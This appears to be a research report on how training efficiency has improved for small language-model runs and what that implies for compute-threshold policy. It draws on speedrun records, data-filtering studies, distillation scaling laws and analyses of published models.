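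A compute limit would also make some discoveries harder. The transformer's advantage at 10^15 FLOP was modest, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers confined to small experiments may overlook an innovation that would be very valuable at scale. But developers who remain under the limit would lose little by missing such an innovation, because they could not have used most of its benefit.

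Forethought thinks the experience of 2012 to 2023 could mislead in either direction. Slow progress at a fixed 10^18 FLOP suggests slow progress under any future limit, but different algorithms may become useful at each level of compute, and a much higher limit might leave researchers with many more improvements to find. No experiment has tested how research would change if budgets stopped growing. The nearest evidence comes from small training runs that researchers have deliberately tried to make more efficient. For attempts to match GPT-2, Cunningham and colleagues report a 2.5-fold yearly gain, well above the 1.3-fold to 1.4-fold calculated for 10^16 FLOP.

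## Progress measured directly in small training runs

Some measurements of progress in small runs come from models that people have trained, without extending a fitted line to other budgets. Most of those that count progress in FLOP show gains of roughly 1.6-fold a year at budgets between about 10^17 and 10^20 FLOP. That is faster than the extrapolated 20-fold total at 10^16 FLOP implies, but much slower than threefold a year. The larger figures for small runs, such as a 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2, also include the effects of cheaper chips and faster software.

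### Seven years of recipes and datasets

An experiment from September 2026 measured the gains from better models and better data separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters chose one open model recipe and one public text dataset. A recipe covers the network design, optimizer, learning-rate schedule and initial parameter values. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The datasets run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and much more carefully filtered.

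The experimenters trained combinations of these at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, or 26 cents to $26 a run at the price used earlier. At each budget they tried several model sizes and used the loss on held-out text to find the best one. Loss is a poor measure for comparing models trained on different text, so they compared the final models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. The table gives the compute-equivalent gains for matching the 2019 versions at 10^19 FLOP.

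| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Yearly gain | Range (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 | 1.19 to 1.29 |
| Dataset | 12 | 1.51 | 1.45 to 1.57 |
| Both together | about 15 | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 |

With both improvements, a run of about 7 × 10^17 FLOP, costing less than $2, matches a 2019-style run of 10^19 FLOP. That is about a 14-fold cut in compute over six years, whereas progress of threefold a year would have cut it 730-fold. All the recipes are transformers, so the 3.7-fold gain does not include the switch from LSTMs. It is still larger than the 1.33-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured for newer transformer components, although they compared losses instead of test scores and did not include the optimizer.

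#### Why the gains do not multiply to 44

If the recipe and dataset gains were independent, they would multiply to a 44-fold saving in compute. The measured joint gain is a third of that, with a range of 11 to 20. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that a developer who already has the 2025 data gains only another 1.25-fold from the 2025 recipe.

The experimenters consider interactions between recipes and data minor. At 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP, a model that adds a fixed number of points for each recipe and each dataset explains 88% of the variation in scores. But even when points add exactly, the compute savings may not multiply. Suppose that cutting the budget from 10^19 to 10^18 FLOP lowers the score by 4 points, and cutting it to 10^17 lowers it by another 8. A recipe that adds 2 points then cuts the compute needed for the same score by a factor of 3.2, and a dataset that adds 4 points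 cuts it by a factor of 10. Together they add 6 points, which cuts it by a factor of 18 instead of 32, because scores fall faster in the smaller runs.

The 88% comes from a grid with only one run per combination, so a real overlap between the two is also possible. For example, the experimenters' version of the GPT-3 recipe became unstable on the Pile, an older and more varied collection. A newer recipe that prevents such problems may help less on cleaner text.

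Scale dependence could also explain part of the shortfall. With the 2025 data, the run that matches the old score is 12 times smaller, and the new recipe may save less at that size. But scale dependence would explain the whole shortfall only if the recipe's gain grew 2.7-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. That is faster than the 1.9-fold growth in the transformer's lead over the LSTM, so scale dependence probably explains only a small part of the shortfall.

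Whatever the cause, 15 is the relevant figure for a developer who adopts both improvements.

#### Limits of the experiment

The experimenters expect the true uncertainty in the recipe gain to be wider than their error range. They tuned little besides the learning rate, and for OLMo-2 they used settings that Ai2 had published for small models. Every run used the same tokenizer, batch size and context of 2,048 tokens, so the results exclude gains from better tokenizers and gains that appear only at longer contexts. They also tested one recipe and one dataset per year, which may not have been the best of that year.

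Some results were erratic. The NeoX recipe beat GPT-2's at every budget except the largest. The Pile did worse than OpenWebText, perhaps because patents, legal opinions and code are little help with OLMES questions. The order could easily be different on a coding test.

The experimenters also doubt that saving compute was the main value of better recipes. Many of those changes made much larger runs possible by keeping training stable or reducing the memory needed, and an experiment at 10^19 FLOP cannot measure that benefit. Careful filtering may matter less in larger models, which have more capacity to spare on poor text, but the quantity of data matters more. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP needs 5.8 billion tokens, and OpenWebText has 9 billion. A run of 10^20 FLOP needs 18 billion and would have to repeat the collection.

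### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to make one small training run as fast as possible. Contestants train a model of about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text. Everyone uses eight Nvidia H100 chips. The starting program took 45 minutes in 2024. In June 2026, Wang (2026) reported a time of 77.34 seconds from Recursive, a company that uses AI for AI research. At $3 per chip-hour, the cost of a run fell from $18 to about 50 cents.

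The NanoGPT speedrun record time has fallen 35-fold in about two years, but most of the improvement came early. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record was already down to 3 minutes by January 2025. Since then it has fallen about 1.8-fold a year.

The early speedups came mostly from applying several years of other people's research to an old design. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, classified the first 77 records, which together brought a 31-fold speedup. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6. The pace of the contest is therefore a poor measure of how quickly researchers discover new techniques.

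Hans Gundlach allows for this in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) by spreading the improvement over the seven years since GPT-2. On that basis, the FLOP needed for training fell 1.61-fold a year, or about 28-fold in total. Although the contest measures time, Gundlach attributes nearly all the speedup to using fewer operations and only a factor of 1.1 to performing them faster. The starting program already used highly optimized software. The FLOP counts are approximate because AI coding tools estimated them from the contest's records.

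Gundlach notes that the speedrun's 1.61-fold yearly gain is very close to the 1.58-fold yearly gain at 10^18 FLOP in the earlier research on LSTMs and transformers. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the 1.58-fold rate covers 2012 to 2023 and includes the switch to transformers. For 2019 to 2023, the years both estimates cover, the earlier research implies a total gain of 2.85-fold and the speedrun rate implies 6.8-fold. Gundlach suspects that contestants have tuned their methods too closely to the benchmark and that the earlier research missed some innovations.

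The contest's 28-fold gain is much larger than the 3.7-fold gain from public recipes, even though both hold the data fixed. The two gains are based on different measures of performance, and some contest tricks are probably useless for any other target. But Ai2 designed its recipe for models with billions of parameters, while contestants optimize for a single small run. A small developer may therefore do considerably better by starting from speedrun code than by shrinking a recipe meant for large models. The contest's larger gain also gives some support to Cunningham and colleagues' suggestion that researchers would find more savings at a fixed budget if they looked for them.

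### What made GPT-2 600 times cheaper to match

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs nanochat, an open project that trains a small chatbot from scratch. One of its goals is to match the largest GPT-2 model as quickly as possible on CORE, a score that combines 22 tests. In a January 2026 statement that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy estimated that OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train that model in 2019, using 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors for a week. nanochat beat GPT-2's score in 3.04 hours on eight H100s, for about $73. The cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

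Karpathy's write-up, *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, credits better hardware, software, algorithms and data, without saying how much each contributed. Steven Byrnes offers one possible split in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*:

- 6-fold from cheaper hardware
- 5-fold from better learning algorithms
- 2.5-fold from optimizations that make the hardware do the same work faster
- 8-fold from better data

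Byrnes presents these numbers as a quick sanity check and did not examine nanochat's code in detail. The large share attributed to data is plausible because CORE tests knowledge and reasoning, and nanochat trained on educational web pages. Only the improvements in algorithms and data reduce FLOP, and in this split they account for a 40-fold reduction, or 1.7-fold a year.

The known costs allow a rough check. The nanochat run used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, according to documentation on Mintlify. OpenAI did not disclose how many tokens GPT-2 processed in training. Karpathy estimates 100 billion, and Gundlach thinks the true number could be three times higher or lower. The table uses the 6ND rule to calculate GPT-2's training compute for each of these token counts, and calculates the rest of the saving from the chips' prices and peak speeds.

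| Source of the saving | Byrnes | GPT-2 trained on 33 billion tokens | On 100 billion | On 300 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer FLOP | 40 | 7.5 | 23 | 68 |
| Cheaper chips for the same peak speed | 6 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Running closer to peak speed | 2.5 | 12.5 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Total | 600 | 590 | 590 | 590 |
| Yearly gain in FLOP | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

The total compute that OpenAI's chips could have supplied is known, so a lower estimate of what GPT-2 used implies that the chips ran further below their peak speed. If GPT-2 was trained on 33 billion tokens, they ran at under 4% of peak, which seems too low for a leading laboratory. The figure would be 11% at 100 billion tokens and 33% at 300 billion, compared with about 46% for nanochat's chips. The two right-hand columns are therefore more believable, and their yearly gains of 1.6-fold and 1.8-fold are close to the other small-run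 measurements.

The 700-fold fall in training time that Cunningham and colleagues cite is for matching GPT-2's loss, not its test scores, and it assumes fixed hardware, so cheaper chips play no part. METR traces a nearly identical figure, 707-fold, to an analysis by Parker Whitfill that includes lower-precision arithmetic and faster attention software. Whitfill and Gundlach both estimate that the FLOP required fell by about 1.6-fold to 1.7-fold a year, or 27-fold to 41-fold in total. The remaining factor of about 20 comes from performing operations faster. The 2.5-fold yearly fall in training time is therefore not comparable with the 1.3-fold to 1.4-fold calculated for 10^16 FLOP, and the gap is much smaller when both are measured in FLOP.

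Running operations faster still saves money, because developers pay for chips by the hour. But Byrnes points out that these savings are limited. A program that already runs at 46% of a chip's peak speed can get only about twice as fast without using fewer operations, less precise arithmetic or a better chip.

#### Later nanochat records

Karpathy cut nanochat's training time to 2.91 hours in early February 2026 by using 8-bit arithmetic for some calculations, and then to 2.76 hours with larger batches. The biggest single reduction came in March, when replacing the educational web pages in the training data with ClimbMix, a dataset from Nvidia, brought the time down to about two hours, according to Blockchain News' *Karpathy's nanochat Hits 2-Hour GPT-2 Training on 8x H100*. Three other well-known datasets had made the results worse. ClimbMix may be better text, but choosing a dataset by its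 results on the target tests also favours one that happens to suit those tests.

The latest record RepoPilot lists, from 14 March 2026, is 1.65 hours. At the same rental price, that run would cost about $40, less than a thousandth of what GPT-2 cost to train.

### Speedrun methods in larger runs

The best-known success is Muon, the optimizer that several leading Chinese developers have adopted. Contestants introduced it in the speedrun's third record.

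For the other methods, the evidence comes from much smaller models. Gundlach reports that the speedrun's combined gains look similar at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though slightly larger in the smaller model. A second track of the contest uses a model of about 350 million parameters, and most of its improvement came from methods already used in the main track. These results are consistent with what Gundlach and colleagues concluded from their own experiments, that most refinements save the same proportion of compute at every scale.

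nanochat provides another test, since Karpathy took many of its improvements from the speedrun. Eight H100s running at full speed for 77 seconds perform about 6 × 10^17 FLOP, so nanochat's run of 4 × 10^19 was at least 65 times as large as the current speedrun record. The project's rules, as Mintlify describes them, require that a change be likely to work across models of different depths. Apidog's *Train Your Own ChatGPT* attributes the improvement from 2.02 to 1.65 hours to changes found on 12-layer models and then applied to a 24-layer one.

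Together, these results show that many improvements found in small runs still help when compute increases about 100-fold, but they don't show that the same improvements would help at 10^24 FLOP. Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, has said that some of them are unlikely to scale. Gundlach suggests that others may be tricks for one size, such as a specific learning-rate adjustment. Small developers can still use such tricks.

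### The cost of further gains

In a study of how well AI agents do research, METR (2026) measured how much work it took to improve the speedrun record. From January 2025 to April 2026, the record time fell by 57% through many small changes, none worth more than 8%. Each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work throughout, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. If small-run efficiency were close to a limit, the work needed for each 1% should have increased.

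The steady labour cost of each 1% cut in the record suggests that contestants were not yet running out of ideas. That cost is a rough figure, because it relies on interviews with two contributors and on estimates from a language model of how long each change took. The result surprised METR, which doubts that it would hold over a wider range. At a constant $2,500 for each 1% cut, halving the record again would cost about $170,000 in labour.

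AI agents also found small improvements. METR had six models work on a version of the program from March 2026, spending up to $10,000 on each. The best two made the program 1% to 1.5% faster when METR retested their solutions, and the two weakest made no real progress. The contest's maintainer judged that some of the gains came from changes too fragile to accept. METR's setup probably wasted money on unnecessary experiments, but METR expects a cheaper setup would have found much the same improvements.

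Agents have done better on another track of the contest, which fixes the model and data and allows changes only to the optimizer. In May 2026, Prime Intellect, an AI company, reported that agents had cut the number of training steps from the human record of 2,990 to 2,930. The agents were good at combining and tuning existing methods but struggled to come up with new ones. By August, the best result in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* was 2,726 steps, about 9% below the human record, which shows there was still room for improvement at this scale.

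Efficiency gains save little money in small runs. A speedrun costs about 50 cents, so a 1% improvement saves half a cent per run, and it would take nearly 500,000 runs to recover $2,500 of labour. In a $2.6 million run of 10^24 FLOP, the same 1% saves $26,000. Companies therefore have good reason to pay for improvements to large runs, whereas small developers depend mostly on volunteers, academics and improvements that carry over from larger models.

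### Evidence from published models

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examines 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The study did not involve training any models, so the selection problems described earlier could affect its results. However, it covers many models well below the frontier, and it separates progress shared by the whole field from the advantages of particular developers.

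Their measure is the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, expressed as log-odds so that equal steps are comparable near the top and bottom of the scale. A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.79. At equal compute, models from the last third of the period scored 0.69 higher than those from the first third. The shared gain is therefore

10^(0.69 / 0.79) ≈ 7.5

This is about 3.5-fold a year between the midpoints of the two periods. But progress was not steady, because models from the middle third had already gained slightly more (0.70).

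Differences between developers were larger than the gain they shared. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as a group of small developers, and Microsoft 61 times as efficiently. Efficiency also varied widely among models from the same developer, with a 41-fold gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. A small developer could therefore gain more from learning the best existing methods than from waiting two years for the field to advance. It is unclear how much of Microsoft's advantage others could copy, because the calculation leaves out any compute used to prepare the training data.

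The models trained with the least compute improved particularly fast. Among major developers, the compute needed to score about 15%, after correcting for guesses, fell 50-fold, from 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 2.5 × 10^21 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. But Nvidia made Minitron by shrinking a larger model, and the figure for Minitron excludes the compute used to train that model. With small developers included, the reduction was nearly 8,000-fold, which implies a training run of about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP. A figure based on whichever of hundreds of models used the least compute is very sensitive to outliers, such as a model that had seen the test questions.

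A comparison by size, however, suggests that small models gained much less than large ones. Mertens and colleagues split 122 models from major developers at the median training compute. By the same conversion, the shared gain was about 51-fold for the larger models and 1.7-fold for the smaller ones. Scale-dependent innovations would produce this pattern, but with 61 models in each half, the estimates are very imprecise. The approximate 95% intervals are 4 to 700 for the larger models and 0.25 to 12 for the smaller ones, so they overlap, and the second includes 1, which would mean no progress. Part of the difference arises because scores rose less with compute among the larger models, so the same improvement in score converts to a larger compute multiple. If the full sample's slope were used for both groups, the gains would be about 10-fold and 2-fold.

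Another of their tests counts against scale dependence, since the effect of extra compute on scores did not change significantly over the period. But all the models came long after the switch to transformers, and the "small" ones were small only by the standards of a major developer, so the results are weak evidence about runs of 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP.

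## Data quality, distillation and borrowed compute

Better data may favour small budgets, unlike the transformer and compute-optimal training, because a small model has little capacity to spare for poor text. Distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs) can make small runs look even more efficient, but only because someone else has already trained the larger model.

### The case that most progress is data progress

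In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that the term "algorithmic progress" is misleading because much of the progress it describes comes from better data. Millidge's main example is Qwen3, a 2025 family of Chinese models that performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 despite having almost the same architecture and training setup. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training data also included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which resemble the tests researchers use to compare models.

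Millidge admits that the evidence is thin, and the Qwen3 comparison doesn't isolate data quality, because its datasets were larger as well as better. Millidge proposed a fairer test, which is to train old and new recipes on both old and new data with the same compute. *pretraining progress is mostly data*, the September 2026 experiment described earlier, did roughly this and measured a 12-fold gain from data, far more than from recipes. But it did not test synthetic data, which is central to Millidge's argument.

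Training on practice questions can raise a model's score on similar questions without making it much better at predicting Wikipedia articles, which is closer to what Ho and colleagues measured. Better data could therefore explain much of the 6-fold or 16-fold yearly progress measured by test scores, and a smaller part of the threefold yearly progress measured by loss.

### Filtering and mixing web text

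*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared datasets while keeping the training recipe fixed. It started with 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Simple rules removed spam and repetitive pages, a program removed duplicates, and a classifier then kept the top-rated 10% of the remaining documents.

The best classifier for filtering web text was also one of the least compute-intensive. It looks only at single words and pairs of words. Its examples of text to keep came from popular posts on a Reddit forum for simple explanations and a collection of largely AI-written instructions and answers. In a comparison at 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, it produced a CORE score of 30.2, compared with 28.6 when a language model judged each document. Mixing in Wikipedia, books and other selected sources raised the score of C4, an older web collection, by 2.2 points but lowered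 the score of the new dataset, DCLM-Baseline, by 1.2 points, so mixing seems to help mainly when the web text is poorly filtered.

A model with 7 billion parameters trained on DCLM-Baseline beat Llama 2 7B by 5 points on a broad set of exam questions with a seventh of the compute. Some of that saving has nothing to do with data quality. Llama 2 saw nearly 290 tokens per parameter and the newer model only 40, and such heavy overtraining uses compute inefficiently. Scores from models trained with the same recipe are a better guide:

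| Training data | CORE score at 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP | CORE score at 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 23.7 | 34.2 |
| RefinedWeb (rules and deduplication only) | 25.1 | 36.9 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 31.1 | 44.1 |

If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, a model trained on DCLM-Baseline needs about 5 × 10^20 FLOP to match the score of one trained on C4 with 5.7 × 10^21, or about one-eleventh of the compute. DCLM-Baseline's lead over C4 grew from 7.4 to 9.9 points as compute rose 24-fold. Two budgets are too few to establish that scores rise faster with compute on DCLM-Baseline, but filtering shows no sign of losing value in this range.

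Small runs are also fairly good for choosing training data. Across ten datasets, Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between scores from runs of 2 × 10^19 FLOP and scores from runs of 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP. The correlation rose to 0.98 when the smaller runs used 9.4 × 10^20 FLOP.

*DataComp-LM* relied on researchers' intuition to choose the examples its classifier should match. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) instead ranks web documents by their similarity to the practice questions published with standard tests. In more than 500 runs between 10^19 and 10^22 FLOP, this method needed 4.7 times less compute than training without such selection and 2.1 times less than DCLM-Baseline. Data selected to match 39 unrelated tests still equaled or beat the other datasets, so the gain does not come only from selecting data that resembles the tests used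 for scoring. But models aimed at a few standard tests lost some of their broader abilities, which supports Millidge's view that "quality" often means resemblance to the tests. A small developer who wants a model for one job may accept that loss.

### Does better data help small runs more?

Subramanyam and Chen (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, add a term for data quality to the Chinchilla formula and treat poor data as if there were less of it. If one token of good text is always worth q ordinary tokens, a model trained on D good tokens matches a model of the same size trained on q × D ordinary tokens, which takes q times the compute. The gain is then the same at every budget.

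Choosing data could instead make the scaling curve steeper. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, studied image classifiers trained on only the most informative examples. In their theory, if researchers keep a fixed fraction of the examples, error eventually falls with the same power of dataset size as it would without selection. But if they keep a smaller fraction as the supply of examples grows, error can fall exponentially. In their experiments on three image datasets, error also fell faster than the usual power law predicts.

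The result depends on ranking the examples accurately. In theory, discarding more than about three-quarters of the data brought no further benefit when the ranking was moderately inaccurate, and the limit was about half when the ranking was worse. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods which score examples one by one generally can't beat the power law when they keep 30% of the data or less. On ImageNet, Sorscher and colleagues could discard only about 20% of the images without losing accuracy. They also measured how error fell as the number of examples kept increased, which is not the same as training compute. Their work shows that better data could steepen the curve, but it is weak evidence that filtering has done so for language models.

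#### When no filter is best

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found the opposite effect. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from the 240 trillion that Li and colleagues used, and applied five filters that kept between 2% and 50% of it. They then trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the text as often as it helped.

At 15 million parameters, models trained on unfiltered text did worse than those trained on the output of four of the five filters, and more training seemed unlikely ever to close the gap. At 330 million parameters and above, training on unfiltered text eventually gave better results than any of the five filters. Adding documents with their words in random order harmed the 15-million-parameter model, but after enough training it slightly improved the 330-million-parameter one.

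Mohri and colleagues explain this with a simplified linear model in which each kind of text takes up one unit of capacity. Rubbish displaces useful patterns when a model has fewer units than there are kinds of text, but a model with enough units can store the rubbish separately and lose nothing.

They also measured how the crossing point moves as the supply of text grows. With a 1-billion-parameter model, unfiltered text beat RefinedWeb's filter after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, three passes through a 2-billion-token sample and ten through a 10-billion-token one. For the full 240 trillion tokens, they project a crossing near 10^30 FLOP, which is about 2,000 times the compute of Grok 4 and would cost $2.6 trillion at the price used earlier. The full collection is 24,000 times larger than any they tested, so the true figure could be very different.

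Forethought cites this work as an example of an improvement that shrinks as compute grows. The size of the run relative to the supply of good text may matter more than its size alone. The strictest filter left only 14 million tokens of the smallest sample, so models trained on it saw the same text repeatedly. When Mohri and colleagues gave that filter 100 million tokens instead, unfiltered text still did better eventually, but 100 million is also very little. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, saw a similar reversal in models that match images to captions. A filter that kept 10% of the examples raised average accuracy by 7.5 points in a run of 128 million examples. In runs of more than 450 million, the model saw each filtered example over 30 times, and unfiltered data did better.

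A small developer is far from this situation. At 20 tokens per parameter, a compute-optimal run of 10^19 FLOP needs 5.8 billion tokens, and DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion. Using up the dataset at that ratio would take about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to stay important when compute is scarce.

Repetition does not fully explain why larger models do best with looser filters. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* found the same pattern even when no text repeated. The best filter kept the top 3% of documents at 10^20 FLOP and the top 30% at 10^23, although 10^23 is beyond the study's largest runs. Small models therefore need stricter selection, as the capacity argument predicts. But they may not save proportionately more compute, because a larger model with its own best filter may gain just as much. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion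 that runs of 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP gain from better data, without the steep loss at small scale that Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer.

### Distillation and the cost of the teacher

In ordinary training, a model learns only from the token that came next in the text, such as "tea" after "she ordered a cup of". In distillation, a larger model, called the teacher, supplies its probabilities for every possible token, so the smaller model, or student, also learns from the same example that "coffee" was likely and "gravel" was not. Developers can also train the student on text the teacher writes, which is one kind of synthetic data.

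An early success of distillation was DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% as much compute to train. But this method required BERT to be trained first, and training both models took 103% of BERT's compute.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, separate the costs. In simplified form, the total is

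compute = 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

where N_S and N_T are the parameters of the student and the teacher, D_S is the number of tokens the student learns from, and D_T is the number the teacher learned from. The first term is the student's training. The second is the cost of running the teacher on the student's text, and the third is the teacher's own training.

The table applies this formula to a 7.75-billion-parameter teacher and two students, with 20 training tokens per parameter. All three model sizes come from their experiments. Costs use the earlier price of $2.60 per 10^18 FLOP.

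| Compute counted | Student of 198 million parameters | Student of 1.82 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 4.7 × 10^18 FLOP ($12) | 4.0 × 10^20 FLOP ($1,000) |
| Plus running the teacher | 6.6 × 10^19 FLOP ($170) | 9.6 × 10^20 FLOP ($2,500) |
| Plus training the teacher | 7.3 × 10^21 FLOP ($19,000) | 8.2 × 10^21 FLOP ($21,000) |

A dataset of published models would normally record only the first row. For the smaller student, that is about a 1,500th of the compute that went into it. Even if the teacher is already trained, running it takes compute. The second term divided by the first is N_T / 3N_S, so a teacher three times the student's size doubles the compute for the run, and this one multiplies the smaller student's by 14. Developers can reduce that compute by storing and reusing the teacher's outputs. They can also spread the teacher's training over many students.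 With 100 students of the larger size, each one's share of the teacher's training compute would be less than a fifth of its own.

Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters to find when distillation is worthwhile. If a developer must train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training with the same total compute always gives a better model. If the teacher already exists, distillation is more efficient up to a certain budget, which is higher for larger students, and beyond that ordinary training catches up. A better teacher can also produce a worse student if the gap in ability between them is too wide, so a small developer may not get the best result from the strongest model available.

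These results are for loss on web text. Teacher-written explanations or worked solutions might save more compute on particular skills, but the compute used to produce them should be counted in the same way.

### Cheaper copies and new capabilities

The developer of the most capable model has no better teacher to distill from, so it needs the full compute of ordinary training. Once that model exists, others can distill from it and reach a similar level with far less compute of their own. The fixed-capability rate then looks very fast, even if no one has found a way to reach that level from scratch with less compute.

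A student model can sometimes outperform its teacher, as Busbridge and colleagues saw with some weaker teachers. A company can also let its best model think for a long time about a problem, then train the next model to give the same answer more quickly. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that this kind of data will become more important as models approach the level of human experts. So far, most improvements in data have come from removing text far below that level or collecting more text close to it. Developers can go beyond human quality, but they have to create the data themselves, which takes compute and strong models, so companies that already have both would benefit first.

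Borrowed compute probably doesn't explain all the estimates of fast progress. Epoch AI notes that some studies still found very rapid progress after trying to exclude distilled models and synthetic data. But excluding them completely is difficult, because developers often say little about their training data and web pages increasingly contain AI-written text.

### Training a model and paying to use one

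The price of using a given AI capability is falling faster than the compute needed to train it, by most estimates. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. If cheaper chips contribute the 49% yearly improvement given earlier, a factor of nearly 9 is left for smaller models, better software, competition between sellers and other causes. *Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and others, is the source of the threefold estimate from companies' prices mentioned earlier. That estimate is lower partly because it excludes the effects of competition and cheaper chips.

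Neither figure measures the rate of progress in training. Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that distillation is the main reason for the threefold fall, because each new generation of large models yields better small ones. In the example above, distilling the 7.75-billion-parameter teacher into the 1.82-billion-parameter student cuts inference compute per token by more than three-quarters, with some loss of quality, but raises total training compute by about 13%.

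People who only use models benefit directly from falling prices. Developers who train models benefit indirectly, because text from a teacher model also becomes cheaper, provided the seller lets customers train on it. Developers who train from scratch on web text benefit only from the part of the price drop that comes from cheaper chips and better software.

### What a small developer can do alone

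A small developer without access to larger models can still download a well-filtered public dataset, test a few alternatives in short runs, and train a simple classifier to find text suited to a particular task. Others have already paid for most of the necessary experiments, and their results are almost free to use.

This independence is only partial. The classifier behind DCLM-Baseline was trained partly on AI-written text, and other public filters rely on language models' judgments of quality. These datasets therefore depend on a little borrowed compute, though far less than a distilled model does. Most of them are also selected from the same web archive, so better filtering can't keep producing 12-fold gains indefinitely.

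Distillation and large-scale synthetic data require a larger "teacher" model, which the developer can download or whose outputs they can pay for. For a developer with $1,000 to spend, a good free teacher may be worth more than several years of improvements in training recipes. If companies stopped releasing or selling stronger models, small developers could still use the teachers already available, but they would again have to rely on ordinary training for any capability beyond those teachers'.

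## What follows for small developers and for compute thresholds

If better algorithms have mostly helped large training runs, developers with small budgets should catch up more slowly than headline rates suggest, and legal limits on training compute should stay useful for longer. The argument has four steps:

1. Most of the measured efficiency gains came from innovations that help more at larger scale.
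2. Small developers train with budgets at which those innovations help much less.
3. The capability that small developers can reach therefore rises more slowly than headline rates imply.
4. A fixed limit on training compute therefore keeps covering the most capable models for longer.

The evidence for the first three steps is reasonably good for runs of 10^16 to 10^19 FLOP. The last step concerns limits of 10^24 FLOP and above, where scale dependence could just as easily make a limit fail sooner.

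### Which budgets count as small

The claim about where the gains came from rests on the 88% share that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the transformer and compute-optimal training. Those two innovations still accounted for most of the gains when the researchers varied the gap between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents, so the claim is fairly safe for pretraining between 2012 and 2023. It applies less well to the years since, because developers had already adopted both innovations. *pretraining progress is mostly data* attributes many of the gains of the last two years to reinforcement learning, and Forethought knows of no study that shows how the efficiency gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute.

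The benefit of a scale-dependent innovation depends on how many FLOP a run uses, whereas policy arguments usually call a developer small relative to its rivals. On the trend given earlier, a run of 10^24 FLOP uses less than a thousandth of the compute of the largest runs of late 2026. But it uses three times as much as GPT-3, and far more than the 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP at which the fitted curves already give a several-thousandfold gain. A company that can spend $2.6 million on such a run is small next to OpenAI, but it has benefited enormously from the transformer, and much more than a student with $26 for a run of 10^19 FLOP.

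As chips get cheaper, small developers slowly reach the amounts of training compute where algorithmic gains are larger. If chip performance per dollar keeps rising 49% a year, a fixed dollar budget will buy ten times as many FLOP after about six years. Each tenfold increase in compute raises the transformer's advantage over the LSTM about 2.4-fold, so small developers get part of the transformer's gain later than large developers did, without any new algorithm.

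### What small developers can reach

In direct measurements at 10^17 to 10^20 FLOP, efficiency has improved by roughly 1.6-fold a year. Over five years, that rate cuts the compute needed for a given result about tenfold, compared with 243-fold at the headline rate.

Some small training runs have become more efficient by more than 1.6-fold a year. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year. They also cite a doubling of chip performance per dollar every two years, which leaves about 2.7-fold a year for better algorithms and software. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed for a modest test score fell 50-fold, which is also faster than 1.6-fold a year, although the last model in that series was made by shrinking a larger one.

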